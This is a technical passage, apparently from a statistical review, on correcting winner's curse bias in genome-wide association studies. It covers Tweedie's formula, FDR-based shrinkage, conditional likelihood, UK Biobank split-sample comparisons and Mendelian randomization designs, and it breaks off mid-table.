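Herbert Robbins credited Tweedie's formula to letters from Maurice Tweedie, according to Tan, Simon and Witten's *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence* (2014). *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) traces it further back, to Dyson in 1926 and Eddington in 1940. Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) brought it to wide attention as a correction for selection bias. Du and Hu derived a counterpart for chi-squared statistics in *An Empirical Bayes Method for Chi-Squared Data* (2019). The program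 *SumVg* applies the original formula to every variant in a GWAS to estimate how much heritability they explain in total.

### Estimating the slope from a histogram

Ferguson and colleagues adapted Efron's approach to genetic scans in *Empirical Bayes Correction for the Winner's Curse in Genetic Association Studies* (2013). Their method needs only summary statistics:

1. Calculate the z-statistic of every variant, and divide the range from the lowest to the highest into bins of equal width.
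2. Count the variants in each bin.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the counts by Poisson regression on a natural cubic spline, a chain of cubic curves joined smoothly. Choose its flexibility by the Bayesian information criterion, which balances a close fit against the number of parameters.
4. Take the log of the fitted curve and find its slope at each observed z numerically. The curve estimates p(z) only up to a constant factor, but a constant doesn't affect the slope of the log.
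5. Add the slope to z, and multiply by the standard error to get the corrected effect.

These steps don't use the significance threshold, so a variant gets the same correction whatever cut-off the researchers choose. If the true density were known, the method would have the lowest possible mean squared error over all the variants. It would also have the lowest among the significant variants alone, because the posterior mean minimizes expected squared error at each value of z.

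In practice the density has to be estimated from the data. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) shows that, for z-statistics, the error this adds to a corrected estimate equals the error in the estimated slope of the log density. That error is tiny in the middle of the distribution but larger in the tails, where the top hits lie and there are few variants from which to estimate the slope.

In the scan with 1,000 real effects, about 157,000 variants have a z between 1 and 3, enough to estimate the slope of the log density near z = 2 to within about 0.01. Only about 11 have a z between 7 and 9. A straight line fitted to the log density in that range would have a slope with a standard error of more than 0.5, and the correction being estimated from that slope is 0.8.

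Linkage disequilibrium makes the tail even harder to estimate. One strong signal can give dozens of correlated variants similar z-statistics and create a bump in the histogram. On the side of the bump nearer zero, the estimated density rises with distance from zero, so Tweedie's formula increases the estimates instead of shrinking them.

Ferguson and colleagues handled the tail with a second estimator that combines the empirical Bayes and conditional likelihood estimates, depending on which has the shorter 95% interval. They report less selection bias in simulated and real data. According to Forde and colleagues, the gain in accuracy was clearest for variants with smaller effects, and other corrections could do better for the largest. Forde and colleagues disliked combining two such different estimators and tried other ways to stabilize the tail, such as requiring the density to decrease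 steadily away from zero.

Correlation between estimates also changes the size of the bias. Tan and colleagues prove that if all true effects are equal and every pair of estimates has correlation ρ, the ranking bias is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent estimates, or about 71% when ρ = 0.5. They note that empirical Bayes corrections usually assume independence and can perform very poorly when estimates are correlated. Tweedie's formula still holds for each variant on its own, but correlation makes p(z) harder to estimate, and the formula ignores information from neighbouring variants about the same signal.

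### Turning adjusted p-values back into z-statistics

Bigdeli, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *A simple yet accurate correction for winner's curse*, adjust the p-values for the number of tests, as researchers already do, and convert the results back to z-statistics. The adjustment moves p-values toward 1, which corresponds to a z of zero, so the z-statistics shrink toward zero. This method doesn't require estimating a density.

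They use the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the results that pass a cut-off. To get the adjusted p-value, multiply each p-value by the number of variants and divide by its rank, with rank 1 for the smallest. (A further step keeps the adjusted values in the same order.) The corrected statistic is

z* = sign(z) × Φ⁻¹(1 − p*/2)

where p* is the adjusted p-value. Suppose a variant has a z of 6 in a scan of a million, which is a p-value of about 2 in a billion. If it is the top result, its adjusted p-value is 0.002 and its corrected z is 3.1. If it ranks 1,000th, its adjusted p-value is 2 in a million and its corrected z is 4.8. A scan with many strong results is evidence that large effects are common, so each of them shrinks less.

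The method rests on an analogy, and z* is not a posterior mean. The table compares z* with the posterior mean in the scan with 1,000 real effects, using the average number of variants at least as extreme as each z to set its rank.

| Observed z | Variants at least as extreme | FDR method | True posterior mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 269 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 114 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 58 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
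| 8 | 11 | 6.5 | 7.2 |

The FDR method overcorrects the significant results here. Bigdeli and colleagues found the same tendency in their simulations, which were modelled on 180 loci for height. The simulations used 2.9 million variants and between 22,500 and 360,000 people. But their method had a lower mean squared error than the others when the samples were large and there was a moderate to large number of real signals, because its estimates varied less. The standard empirical Bayes method never beat it in simulations with real effects.

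A modified empirical Bayes method came closest. It splits the variants into 100 sets by putting every hundredth variant along the genome in the same set, so close neighbours fall into different sets. It then estimates a density for each set and averages the corrections. The method took more than 10,000 times as long as the FDR method, and it did worse than the standard empirical Bayes method when no variant had an effect.

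Bigdeli and colleagues also used their method to predict the results of a larger study. An early schizophrenia scan had found 11 significant regions, and a later scan had a sample about four times as large. Quadrupling the sample doubles the expected z-statistic, so they doubled the corrected z-statistics from the first scan and counted the regions that would then pass the genome-wide threshold. They predicted 46 regions, and the larger study found 34 of them.

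The prediction is less impressive than it looks. The larger study included the data from the first, so part of the original error carried over. Eighteen of the 34 regions are in one stretch of chromosome 6, where strong linkage disequilibrium spreads a signal over a long distance. Outside that stretch, the larger study found 16 of the 28 predicted regions. Some misses are unsurprising, though, because regions predicted to land just above the threshold often fall short of it.

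### Why a posterior mean needs no second correction

None of the formulas for the posterior mean includes the significance threshold or the variant's rank. The posterior describes variants with a particular z, and knowing z already settles whether the variant passed the threshold. Learning that it passed adds nothing:

E(μ | z, z > c) = E(μ | z)

The same applies to ranking. If the variants are independent and the prior is known, the other variants' z-statistics affect a variant's rank but add no information about its true effect beyond its own z-statistic.

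Suppose μ follows a normal distribution with variance 1 across a scan, so that the correct shrinkage is to halve each z. Among variants with a z above 5.45, the average z is 5.8 and the average μ is 2.9. Halving each z also gives an average of 2.9, with no adjustment for the threshold.

The estimates are right on average across the variants that passed, but they are still biased for any given true effect. In the same scan, variants with μ = 4 that pass have an average z of 5.9, and halving it gives 2.95, which is too low. For variants with μ = 1, the halved average is 2.8, which is far too high. These errors cancel only when the scan contains effects of each size in the proportions the prior assumes.

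A wrong prior therefore brings the bias back. If researchers set the prior variance to 4 in this scan, they would multiply each z by 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the average estimate among the significant variants would be 4.6, about 60% too high. *On Post-Selection Inference in A/B Tests* (2019) makes the same two points about randomized comparisons of two versions of a product: selection does not affect Bayesian estimates, but a normal prior is a strong assumption.

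Selective reporting can also produce the wrong prior. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) uses 326,060 z-statistics from medical abstracts, where researchers are more likely to report significant results. A density fitted directly to these data would describe only the reported results, so the paper also models the selection. Fitting a prior to a catalogue of significant variants instead of a full scan would cause the same problem.

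Researchers can also correct an estimate twice by mistake. A method for polygenic risk scores by So and colleagues multiplied Tweedie's estimate by the probability that the variant has a real effect. *Leveraging effect size distributions to improve polygenic risk scores* points out that the posterior mean already includes this probability, so multiplying by it again shrinks the estimates too far. In the optic nerve scan, a common variant with a z of 3 has a 43% chance of a real effect and a corrected z of 1.2. Multiplying by 0.43 again would reduce it to 0.5.

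### A prior for variants that have already passed

Whether Bayesian estimates should ever be adjusted for selection is a long-standing question, and García Rasines, in *Selective Inference*, a set of lecture notes, points to work on it by Dawid and Yekutieli. For a genetic scan, the answer depends on which variants the prior describes. Write g(μ) for the prior over the whole scan. Then

g(μ) × φ(z − μ) = [g(μ) × power] × [φ(z − μ) / power]

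The left side is the prior times the ordinary likelihood. On the right, the first bracket is proportional to the distribution of true effects among the significant variants, and the second is the conditional likelihood. Both sides give the same posterior. An analyst with a prior for all the variants in the scan should use the ordinary likelihood, and one with a prior for only the significant variants should use the conditional likelihood.

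Xu and colleagues chose the second approach, which doesn't require the rest of the scan. The spike in their spike-and-slab prior is a probability ξ that the significant variant is a false positive with μ = 0. The slab spreads the remaining probability evenly over positive effects, up to a log odds ratio of 2. That limit is just above 1.7, the log odds ratio for a variant in the immune region of chromosome 6. They describe this effect as perhaps the largest known for a complex disease.

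Because ξ is uncertain, it has its own prior, a Beta distribution. One version, Beta(0.5, 8), has a mean of 6% and suits a researcher who is confident that the association is real. A sceptic could use Beta(8, 0.5), which has a mean of 94%. Xu and colleagues also average the estimates from different versions, so that the result depends less on any one of them.

The next table gives the posterior mean for a variant with a standard error of 0.05 that had to pass the genome-wide threshold. The second column uses a prior with no spike and matches the mean of the conditional likelihood.

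| Observed z | No spike | Confident prior | Sceptical prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.02 |
| 6.0 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

At a z of 8, the choice of prior barely affects the estimate. Near the threshold, the estimate depends almost entirely on how many significant results the researcher believes are false positives. In the scan with 1,000 real effects, about 85 variants pass the threshold, including an average of only 0.05 false positives, so the sceptical prior would be badly wrong. That prior makes more sense for a small study with a loose threshold.

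In simulations, Xu and colleagues' estimates varied less than those from the conditional likelihood and were more accurate at low power. The method needs only the odds ratio, p-value, sample size and threshold, so readers can apply it to a single published association. But with one variant, the data contain almost no information about ξ, so the researcher has to supply it.

### When shrinkage changes the order

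Shrinkage can change which variant comes out on top as well as how large its effect appears. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation τ of 0.01, and compare two variants with the same z of 6:

| Estimate | Standard error | Shrinkage factor | Posterior mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.030 |
| 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.024 |

The second variant's estimate is twice as large, but its posterior mean is smaller. Standard errors often differ this much. If a variant with a frequency of 50% has a standard error of 0.01, one with a frequency of about 7% in the same study has a standard error of 0.02.

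If the standard errors are equal, the order cannot change. For a normal prior this is obvious, since every estimate is multiplied by the same number. For other priors it follows from a companion to Tweedie's formula, which *On Post-Selection Inference in A/B Tests* also gives:

Var(μ | z) = 1 + d²/dz² log p(z)

The right side is also the derivative of the posterior mean with respect to z. A variance is never negative, so the posterior mean never falls as z rises. The estimated posterior mean can still fall if the density is poorly estimated.

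The same argument applies to Ferguson and colleagues' method, which puts the prior on μ, the effect divided by its standard error. The correction keeps the z-statistics in the same order even when the standard errors differ. In the example, both variants have a z of 6 and receive the same corrected z. Multiplying each corrected z by its variant's standard error gives the corrected effects, and the second is still twice the first.

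The two priors differ in what they assume about rare variants. Under a prior on the effects themselves, rare and common variants are equally likely to have a large effect per copy. Under a prior on μ, effects tend to be larger where the standard error is larger, so rare variants tend to have larger effects per copy. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the biology of the trait. Statisticians have also extended Tweedie's formula to unequal standard errors. One method, NEST, estimates the density from observations with similar estimates and similar standard errors, but *On Post-Selection Inference in A/B Tests* warns that it may need a lot of data.

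Ranking by posterior mean has a weakness of its own, because two variants can have different means but posteriors that largely overlap. Crouch, Inshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Effect Size Ranking to Prioritise Genetic Risk Variants in Common Diseases*, developed a measure that takes the overlap into account. In very large studies, hundreds of variants can be significant with tiny effects, and laboratories can follow up only a few. Their measure, the priorityFDR, is

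priorityFDR = FDR + (1 − FDR) × effect priority

Here FDR is the probability that the variant has no effect. The effect priority is the probability that a randomly chosen real effect is larger than this variant's, assuming this variant's is real. A variant with an FDR of 1% and an effect priority of 20% has a priorityFDR of about 21%. A low priorityFDR requires both strong evidence and an effect that is large compared with the others. A common variant with a small but precisely measured effect can have an FDR near zero and still have a high priorityFDR.

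Like Ferguson and colleagues, Crouch's team fit a flexible curve to the histogram of z-statistics without specifying a prior. They then do the same for differences between randomly chosen pairs of variants, which gives the probability that one effect is larger than another. In 100 simulated datasets of 10,000 variables each, the average error rates stayed below the levels the method was meant to guarantee.

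They applied it to a scan of type 1 diabetes with 15,573 patients and more than 155,000 controls. Twenty-six signals had clearly lower priorityFDRs than the other 175. Genes that a separate analysis had linked causally to the disease were unusually close to signals with low priorityFDRs (p = 0.005), and so were genes in the IL-2 pathway (p = 0.003), which regulates immune cells. The IL-2 result is weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.003 would normally be, because a measure that favours large effects was likely to pick out this pathway. Several of its genes have variants with large effects on diabetes risk, and researchers have learned most of what they know about the disease's biology from such variants.

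## The corrections compared on split halves of UK Biobank

Forde and colleagues compared the corrections from the last three sections on the same data, first simulated scans and then UK Biobank. They tested ten estimators that need only summary statistics: three based on the conditional likelihood, five versions of empirical Bayes, Bigdeli and colleagues' FDR method, and their own bootstrap. Most improved on the naive estimates, but those based on the conditional likelihood often made them worse, and all ten failed in one scan for type 2 diabetes.

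### Simulated scans and split samples

The simulations covered the eight combinations of sample size (30,000 or 300,000 people), heritability and polygenicity described in the first section. For each combination, Forde and colleagues generated 100 scans of a million variants, with true effects drawn from a normal distribution. To imitate linkage disequilibrium, they divided the variants into blocks of 100. Within a block, adjacent variants had a correlation of 0.98, which fell to 0.84 for variants ten places apart and 0.41 for those fifty apart. Because they had set the true effects, they could calculate the RMSE of the significant variants before and after each correction.

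The real-data analysis used body mass index (BMI), height and type 2 diabetes. Removing relatives and people of non-European ancestry left about 333,000 people for each trait, who were split at random into two halves. A separate scan covered 7.9 million variants in each half. Each half served once as the discovery sample and once as the replication sample, so the three traits gave six comparisons.

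Nobody knows the true effects in real data, so the estimates from the second half stand in for them. Write a for the corrected estimate from the discovery half, r for the estimate from the other half, and β for the true effect. As in any replication sample, the error in r averages zero and is independent of a. If its variance is se², the average squared gap between a and r is

E[(a − r)²] = E[(a − β)²] + se²

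The first term on the right is the MSE of the corrected estimate, and the second is the noise in the replication estimate. Forde and colleagues averaged the squared gap over all significant variants and subtracted the average se²:

estimated MSE = average of (a − r)² − average of se²

This estimate of the MSE can be negative, even though the true MSE can't. Suppose a corrected log odds ratio is 0.30, and the other half gives 0.31 with a standard error of 0.05. The squared gap is 0.0001 and the noise term is 0.0025, so the estimated MSE is −0.0024. It is negative because the two estimates happen to be closer together than they normally would be, given the noise in the second. Such chance agreement averages out over thousands of independent variants, but may not over two or three signals. Methods can still be compared, because the same noise term is subtracted from every method's score.

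### Results at the genome-wide threshold

In the simulations, the bootstrap reduced the RMSE for significant variants by an average of 15% across the eight architectures and was among the best methods in all of them. The FDR method performed similarly. All the corrections made much less difference with 300,000 people than with 30,000, since there was less bias to remove.

The conditional likelihood estimators increased the RMSE in most of the simulations, especially the larger ones. They reduced the average bias well when the sample was small and the effects were spread over 1% of the variants, where power was lowest, but tended to overcorrect elsewhere.

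The next table gives the estimated MSE in the UK Biobank comparisons, multiplied by 100,000. Effects are on a different scale for each trait, so MSEs can be compared only within a column. The number after each trait shows which half was the discovery sample.

| Estimate | BMI 1 | BMI 2 | Height 1 | Height 2 | Diabetes 1 | Diabetes 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | 65 | 148 | 142 | 206 | 641 | 358 |
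| Conditional likelihood, maximum | 167 | 162 | 457 | 408 | 811 | 217 |
| Conditional likelihood, mean | 71 | 65 | 285 | 239 | 1,004 | 116 |
| Empirical Bayes, straight tails | 36 | 58 | 109 | 146 | 2,354 | 371 |
| Empirical Bayes, constrained shape | 33 | 58 | 116 | 141 | 719 | 252 |
| Bootstrap | 33 | 57 | 111 | 148 | 1,964 | −40 |
| FDR method | 39 | 56 | 115 | 149 | 2,390 | −130 |

For BMI and height, the bootstrap reduced the MSE by an average of 40%, or about 23% in RMSE. Forde and colleagues call it the dominant method on these four comparisons, but its lead is negligible. The average reduction in MSE was also 40% for empirical Bayes with a constrained shape, 39% for the version with straight tails and 37% for the FDR method. Overall, Forde and colleagues conclude more cautiously that, among the methods other than the conditional likelihood, none had a clear advantage and the choice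 comes down to personal preference.

The maximum of the conditional likelihood was worse than the naive estimate in all four comparisons, and in one it more than tripled the MSE. The mean did much better for one half of the BMI data but was worse than the naive estimate in the other three comparisons.

The two empirical Bayes rows differ in how they handle the tails of the distribution of z-statistics. In real data, Ferguson and colleagues' original version sometimes did not shrink the top estimates at all. The version with straight tails makes the log density a straight line beyond the tenth most extreme z-statistic on each side. Its slope is constant there, so every variant in that range gets the same correction in standard errors. The version in the other row requires the density to keep falling as z moves away from zero.

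The version with straight tails can still correct too little. In the simulated scan from MRC IEU, it subtracted only 0.26 standard errors from the largest positive z-statistics and left 82% of the average bias among positive estimates. Its RMSE was 0.0122, compared with 0.0153 for the naive estimate, 0.0084 for the bootstrap and 0.0082 for the FDR method.

Correction was safer at a looser threshold. When Forde and colleagues included every variant with a p-value below 0.0005, all ten methods beat the naive estimate in all six comparisons, including both for diabetes. The empirical Bayes, bootstrap and FDR methods reduced the MSE by 65% to 70% on average. Many variants that pass such a loose threshold have little or no effect, so moving their estimates toward zero is nearly always right.

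### Why every method failed on diabetes

In the first half of the diabetes data, 31 variants passed the genome-wide threshold, and 29 of them had larger estimates in the second half. Every correction lowered the first-half estimates, moving them away from the second-half estimates. Every correction therefore increased the estimated MSE, and the bootstrap tripled it.

The 31 variants carried very little independent information, so this is weaker evidence against the corrections than it looks. When Forde and colleagues removed variants in linkage disequilibrium with a stronger one, only two significant variants remained. Neighbouring variants share most of their error because the same people carry them. If chance made one signal look slightly weak in the first half, all the variants that reflect it looked slightly weak too.

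When the halves swapped roles, 76 variants were significant, and every one had a smaller estimate in the other half. This time the methods that shrank the most did best, and the bootstrap and the FDR method had negative estimated MSEs. The same chance difference between the halves probably explains both results. Variants that were significant in the first half and had larger estimates in the second would mostly have been significant there too, so the 76 variants probably include most of the 31. If chance made a signal weaker in the first half than in the second, shrinkage will look bad when the first half is used for discovery and good when the second half is.

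A milder case occurred in one comparison of the BMI data, where every variant with a z-statistic above 15 had a larger estimate in the other half, the opposite of what the winner's curse predicts. All of these variants were in strong linkage disequilibrium and represented a single signal.

### Linkage disequilibrium and the 30-signal guide

Linkage disequilibrium can also make Tweedie's formula increase estimates instead of shrinking them, as the previous section described. Hawinkel (2025) describes the opposite error, in which correlated estimates make the log density look too steep and the formula corrects too much. This happens because estimates that share an error move together, so within one dataset they are less spread out than their standard errors imply.

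Removing correlated variants before correcting reduces these problems. When Forde and colleagues repeated the UK Biobank analysis with a pruned set, most methods improved on the naive estimate for diabetes. However, that result is based on only two significant variants in one half and four in the other. Across all six pruned comparisons, the most reliable methods were two of the empirical Bayes versions and the FDR method, which reduced the MSE by more than 50% on average.

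The diabetes results led Forde and colleagues to ask how many signals a scan needs before correction is likely to help. Their answer is at least 30 independent significant signals for empirical Bayes, the bootstrap or the FDR method. This threshold applies to signals left after pruning, so the 31 diabetes variants fall far short of it. They describe the investigation behind it as brief, so 30 is best read as a rough figure.

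A simple calculation gives a similar order of magnitude. Suppose the estimates for significant signals are too large by half a standard error on average, with a standard deviation of one standard error, and a correction subtracts half a standard error from each. The correction reduces the total squared error in a given scan if the estimates in that scan are too large by more than a quarter of a standard error on average. This happens about 64% of the time with two independent signals and about 91% of the time with 30. So even a correction that is right on average will often increase the error when a scan has only a few signals.

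A researcher with only two signals still has to report an estimate, and in this example a corrected one is probably better, provided the correction is the right size. But the methods that use all the variants estimate that size from the data, and when there are few real signals, the data contain little information about the tail where those signals lie.

### Why a threshold correction could still predict replication

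The poor results of the conditional likelihood seem to conflict with Palmer and Pe'er's audit of published studies, in which the corrected estimates predicted almost exactly how many loci would replicate. But Palmer and Pe'er used the same estimator that did so badly for height, since the equation they solved for each locus gives the maximum of the conditional likelihood.

Neither paper examines this conflict, but differences in their designs, above all in what they measured, can probably explain it. Palmer and Pe'er predicted a total, in which errors at individual loci can cancel. If two loci each have a 60% chance of replicating and the correction predicts 30% for one and 90% for the other, the expected count is still 1.2. Forde and colleagues squared each variant's error before averaging, so the errors could not cancel. Both outcomes appear in the MRC IEU scan, where the maximum removed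 most of the average bias but increased the RMSE.

Errors in strong effects also matter less when predicting how many loci will replicate. A locus is almost certain to replicate at the 5% level whether its expected replication z-statistic is 6 or 9. That difference of three standard errors barely changes the predicted count, but it adds nine to the squared error.

The studies also differed in power. The discovery samples in the audit total about 1.8 million people across 100 papers, an average of 18,000 per paper, whereas each half of UK Biobank had about 166,000. This difference could matter a lot, judging by the MSE table in the section on the conditional likelihood. At 0.7% power, the maximum of the conditional likelihood has a little over half the MSE of the naive estimate, but at 50% power it has about six times the naive MSE. Smaller studies have more bias to remove, so an overcorrection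 does less harm relative to the original error.

Palmer and Pe'er also kept one randomly chosen variant per locus, which limited the influence of linkage disequilibrium and may have weakened ranking bias. Forde and colleagues' main results include every significant variant, about 70,000 for each half of the height data, so a strong signal with many correlated neighbours counts many times.

In the audit, the corrected estimates were also better than the raw ones at predicting which loci would replicate. The correction doesn't change the order of the z-statistics within a study that uses one threshold, so most of this improvement probably came from comparing loci between studies with different thresholds and sample sizes. It doesn't show that the corrected estimates were accurate for each locus. Palmer and Pe'er call calculations at individual loci "somewhat unreliable", partly because papers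 round their published numbers. They chose the method because some papers reported only one variant, which rules out any correction that needs the whole scan.

A split sample also avoids differences between separate studies, because both halves come from the same population and use the same measurements. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies*, report that the winner's curse often doesn't fully explain replication rates, and they add differences between studies to their model. An estimate that closely matches the other half of UK Biobank could still be wrong for a different cohort.

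Researchers still use the threshold correction for individual loci. *Characterising the genetic architecture of changes in adiposity during adulthood* uses Palmer and Pe'er's version to calculate the sample size needed to replicate each variant, where errors at different loci don't cancel. It sets the threshold at 5.33, the one-sided cut-off for a p-value of 5 in 100 million, but the formula includes both tails, for which the cut-off is 5.45. For a variant with a z of 6.0, the lower threshold gives a corrected z of 4.9 instead of 4.6 and reduces the required sample by about 15%.

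### When no correction is the better choice

Suppose estimates are too large by b on average. Subtracting a fixed amount d from them changes the squared bias from b² to (b − d)² and leaves the variance unchanged, so the mean squared error falls if d is less than 2b and rises if d is more. At the genome-wide threshold, 2b is 1.6 standard errors for a variant with 50% power, 0.5 at 85% power and 0.03 at 99.5%. For a variant with a z of 5.6, maximizing the conditional likelihood lowers the estimate by 5.1 standard errors, which is more than 2b at all three levels of power.

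Real corrections also vary with the observed z, which can add variance. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* compares estimators in simulations where researchers report a result only if z exceeds 1.645. For small effects, the conditional likelihood estimate had less bias than the naive one but a much larger variance and a larger average absolute error. The correction should help most for small effects, and it does with the two-sided genome-wide threshold. The one-sided version does worse because its estimate falls toward minus infinity as z approaches the threshold from above, whereas the two-sided estimate stops at zero.

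The same trade-off appears outside genetics. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) simulated randomized experiments that compare two treatments and report the average outcome under the better one. The experiments had 20 to 100 participants, and the true difference between treatments ranged from zero to one standard deviation of the outcome.

If the treatments are equally good, the winner's average is too high by 0.56 standard errors. Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting was best at removing this bias. They picked a winner on each half of the data, estimated how well it does on the other half, and averaged the two estimates. When one treatment was better by 0.8 standard deviations, they recommend making no correction, whichever of their measures is used, including bias, MSE and the coverage of confidence intervals. With 20 people per treatment, the bias in that case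 is only about 0.02 standard errors.

Splitting the sample can also lead researchers to pick the wrong treatment. Suppose two treatments truly differ by half a standard deviation and each has 20 participants. Berman and colleagues' formula implies that researchers pick the worse treatment 6% of the time if they choose with all the data, and 13% if they choose with half. A bootstrap correction avoids the added risk because researchers still choose with all the data.

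Berman and colleagues also ran simulations modelled on a commercial platform for testing versions of websites, where 82% of the variations had no effect. Shrinkage toward the overall average had the lowest MSE when an experiment compared a few variations, and the bootstrap had the lowest as the number approached ten. The uncorrected averages were still best for choosing which variation to use.

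## Selected variants in Mendelian randomization

Researchers often use variant effects from a GWAS in Mendelian randomization, which estimates how much one trait (the exposure) affects another (the outcome). For example, heavier people have more heart disease, but they also differ from lighter people in income, diet and smoking, so a simple comparison can't isolate the effect of weight. Comparing people by their variants reduces this problem because children inherit variants from their parents more or less at random. If a higher BMI causes heart disease, variants that raise BMI should also raise the risk of heart disease, in proportion to their effect on BMI. *Guidelines for performing Mendelian randomization investigations* (Burgess, Davey Smith and colleagues, 2023) lists three conditions for a valid variant: it is associated with the exposure, it is not associated with the outcome through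 confounding, and it affects the outcome only through the exposure.

Mendelian randomization requires variants that are associated with the exposure, so researchers usually pick ones that are significant in a GWAS of the exposure. If they also take the variants' effects from that GWAS, the winner's curse biases the causal estimate.

### How selection distorts a ratio

With a single variant, the causal estimate is the variant's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the exposure. Suppose each copy of a variant raises BMI by 0.10 units and the log odds of heart disease by 0.008. The causal effect is 0.008 / 0.10 = 0.08 per unit of BMI. If the variant has μ = 4 in the BMI scan and passes the genome-wide threshold, its estimated effect on BMI averages 0.147, and that value gives a causal estimate of 0.054. If selection instead inflated the outcome effect to 0.012, the estimate would be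 0.12.

Researchers usually combine many variants in an inverse-variance-weighted (IVW) estimate:

IVW = Σ(Γ̂ĝ / σ_Y²) / Σ(ĝ² / σ_Y²)

Here ĝ is a variant's estimated effect on the exposure, Γ̂ is its estimated effect on the outcome, and σ_Y is the standard error of Γ̂. The squared ĝ in the denominator is too large on average even without selection, for the same reason that squared QTL effects are. If all the variants have μ = 4, this measurement error alone reduces the causal estimate to about 94% of its true value. Selection at the genome-wide threshold lowers it further, to about 68% of the true value.

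Inflated estimates of the variants' effects on the exposure can't create a false causal effect. If the exposure has no effect on the outcome, a valid variant has no effect on the outcome either, so the ratio of its outcome effect to its exposure effect is still zero on average. Inflated estimates of the effects on the outcome are more serious because they can lead to false positives.

*An empirical investigation into the impact of winner's curse* measured both biases in the 100 random three-way splits of UK Biobank described in the first section. In each split, the researchers selected variants, typically 39, by their association with BMI in one part. They then varied which parts they used to estimate the variants' effects on BMI and on coronary artery disease.

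| Effects taken from the selection sample | Median causal estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.0829 |
| BMI only | 0.0720 |
| Heart disease only | 0.0950 |
| Both | 0.0863 |

Taking the BMI effects from the selection sample lowered the estimate by 13%, and taking the heart disease effects from it raised the estimate by 15%. The increase occurred even though the researchers never selected on heart disease, because when carriers of a variant happened to be unusually heavy in that sample, they also tended to have more heart disease than carriers elsewhere. When both sets of effects came from the selection sample, the two biases largely cancelled.

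Every analysis still found that higher BMI increases the risk. Bigdeli and colleagues' FDR correction recovered little of the lost effect, raising the estimate only from 0.0720 to 0.0733. A stricter significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻¹¹ made the bias much smaller but left fewer variants.

### Using a third sample to choose the variants

MRC IEU's *Winner’s Curse and weak instrument bias in MR* describes the three-sample design as the most common recognized solution and notes that studies rarely use statistical corrections instead. This design uses one sample to select variants, another to estimate their effects on the exposure and a third to estimate their effects on the outcome. In 2013, Burgess, Butterworth and Thompson's *Mendelian Randomization Analysis With Multiple Genetic Variants Using Summarized Data* recommended choosing variants from an independent source.

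Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Powerful genome-wide design and robust statistical inference in two-sample summary-data Mendelian randomization*, used this design to study BMI and coronary artery disease. They selected variants in a Japanese study of 173,430 people, then took the BMI effects from more than 350,000 people in UK Biobank and the disease effects from an international consortium with about 185,000 cases and controls. The selection sample can come from a different population because it supplies no effect sizes. If the selected variants are less strongly associated with BMI in Europeans, the causal estimate is less precise but still free of winner's curse.

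When selection and estimation are separate, weak variants can also be used, provided the method allows for measurement error. Zhao and colleagues used 1,119 independent variants without a significance threshold. These captured almost twice as much genetic variation in BMI as the 44 that passed the genome-wide threshold.

However, a third large sample is often unavailable. Consortia pool most cohorts into one GWAS to maximize power, which leaves few people for a separate study. The exposure and outcome samples should also have similar ancestry, and the same people may have taken part in several studies. Even when three samples exist, using one only for selection leaves less data for estimating the effects.

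### Adding noise to the selection rule

Ma, Wang and Wu (2023), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse in Mendelian Randomization*, showed how to separate selection from estimation within a single exposure GWAS, using only summary statistics. For each variant, they draw a random number Z from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation η, and select the variant if

|z + Z| > λ

They recommend η = 0.5 and λ = 4.06, which corresponds to a p-value of 5 in 100,000.

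The same random number then provides an estimate that is independent of the selection:

initial estimate = z − Z/η²

The initial estimate has mean μ, because Z has mean zero. Its covariance with z + Z is 1 − η²/η² = 0, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. The error in the initial estimate is therefore independent of whether the variant was selected, so the estimate remains unbiased after selection.

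This works much like splitting the sample. With η = 0.5, z + Z has a variance of 1.25, the same as an estimate from 80% of the participants. The initial estimate has a variance of 5, the same as an estimate from the other 20%.

To reduce that variance, Ma and colleagues average the initial estimate over every value of Z that would have led to selection, given the observed z. Bowden and Dudbridge used the same technique to combine discovery and replication samples. The result is

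corrected z = z − D/η

with

- a₊ = (λ − z)/η and a₋ = (−λ − z)/η
- P = 1 − Φ(a₊) + Φ(a₋), the probability of selecting a variant with this z
- D = [φ(a₊) − φ(a₋)] / P, the average of Z/η over the draws that select it

The table applies the formula with the recommended settings.

| Observed z | Probability of selection | Corrected z |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 | 2% | −2.0 |
| 3.5 | 13% | 0.3 |
| 4.06 | 50% | 2.5 |
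| 4.5 | 81% | 3.8 |
| 5.0 | 97% | 4.9 |
| 6.0 | almost 100% | 6.0 |

A corrected value of −2.0 should not be reported as the effect of a variant with a z of 3. The corrected values are right on average for each true effect, with such low values balancing others that are too high. No unbiased estimator exists with a fixed threshold, but the noise makes one possible by spreading the correction over z-statistics on both sides of the threshold.

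The last step is to put the corrected effects into the IVW formula and remove the measurement error from the denominator. Write g̃ for the corrected z multiplied by its standard error σ_X. An estimate of the variance of the corrected z is

v = 1 + {D² − [a₊φ(a₊) − a₋φ(a₋)] / P} / η²

and the rerandomized IVW (RIVW) estimate is

RIVW = Σ(Γ̂g̃ / σ_Y²) / Σ[(g̃² − vσ_X²) / σ_Y²]

Ma and colleagues keep the variant with the smallest standard error from each correlated group, because picking the one with the smallest p-value would bring back some of the bias.

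### Tests with a known answer

Ma and colleagues simulated scans of 200,000 independent variants with a true causal effect of 0.2. The table compares three methods at two levels of heritability for the exposure. Ordinary IVW used the genome-wide threshold, while RIVW and the three-sample design used the looser one. The three-sample estimates are also corrected for measurement error.

| Heritability | Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Coverage of 95% interval | Variants |
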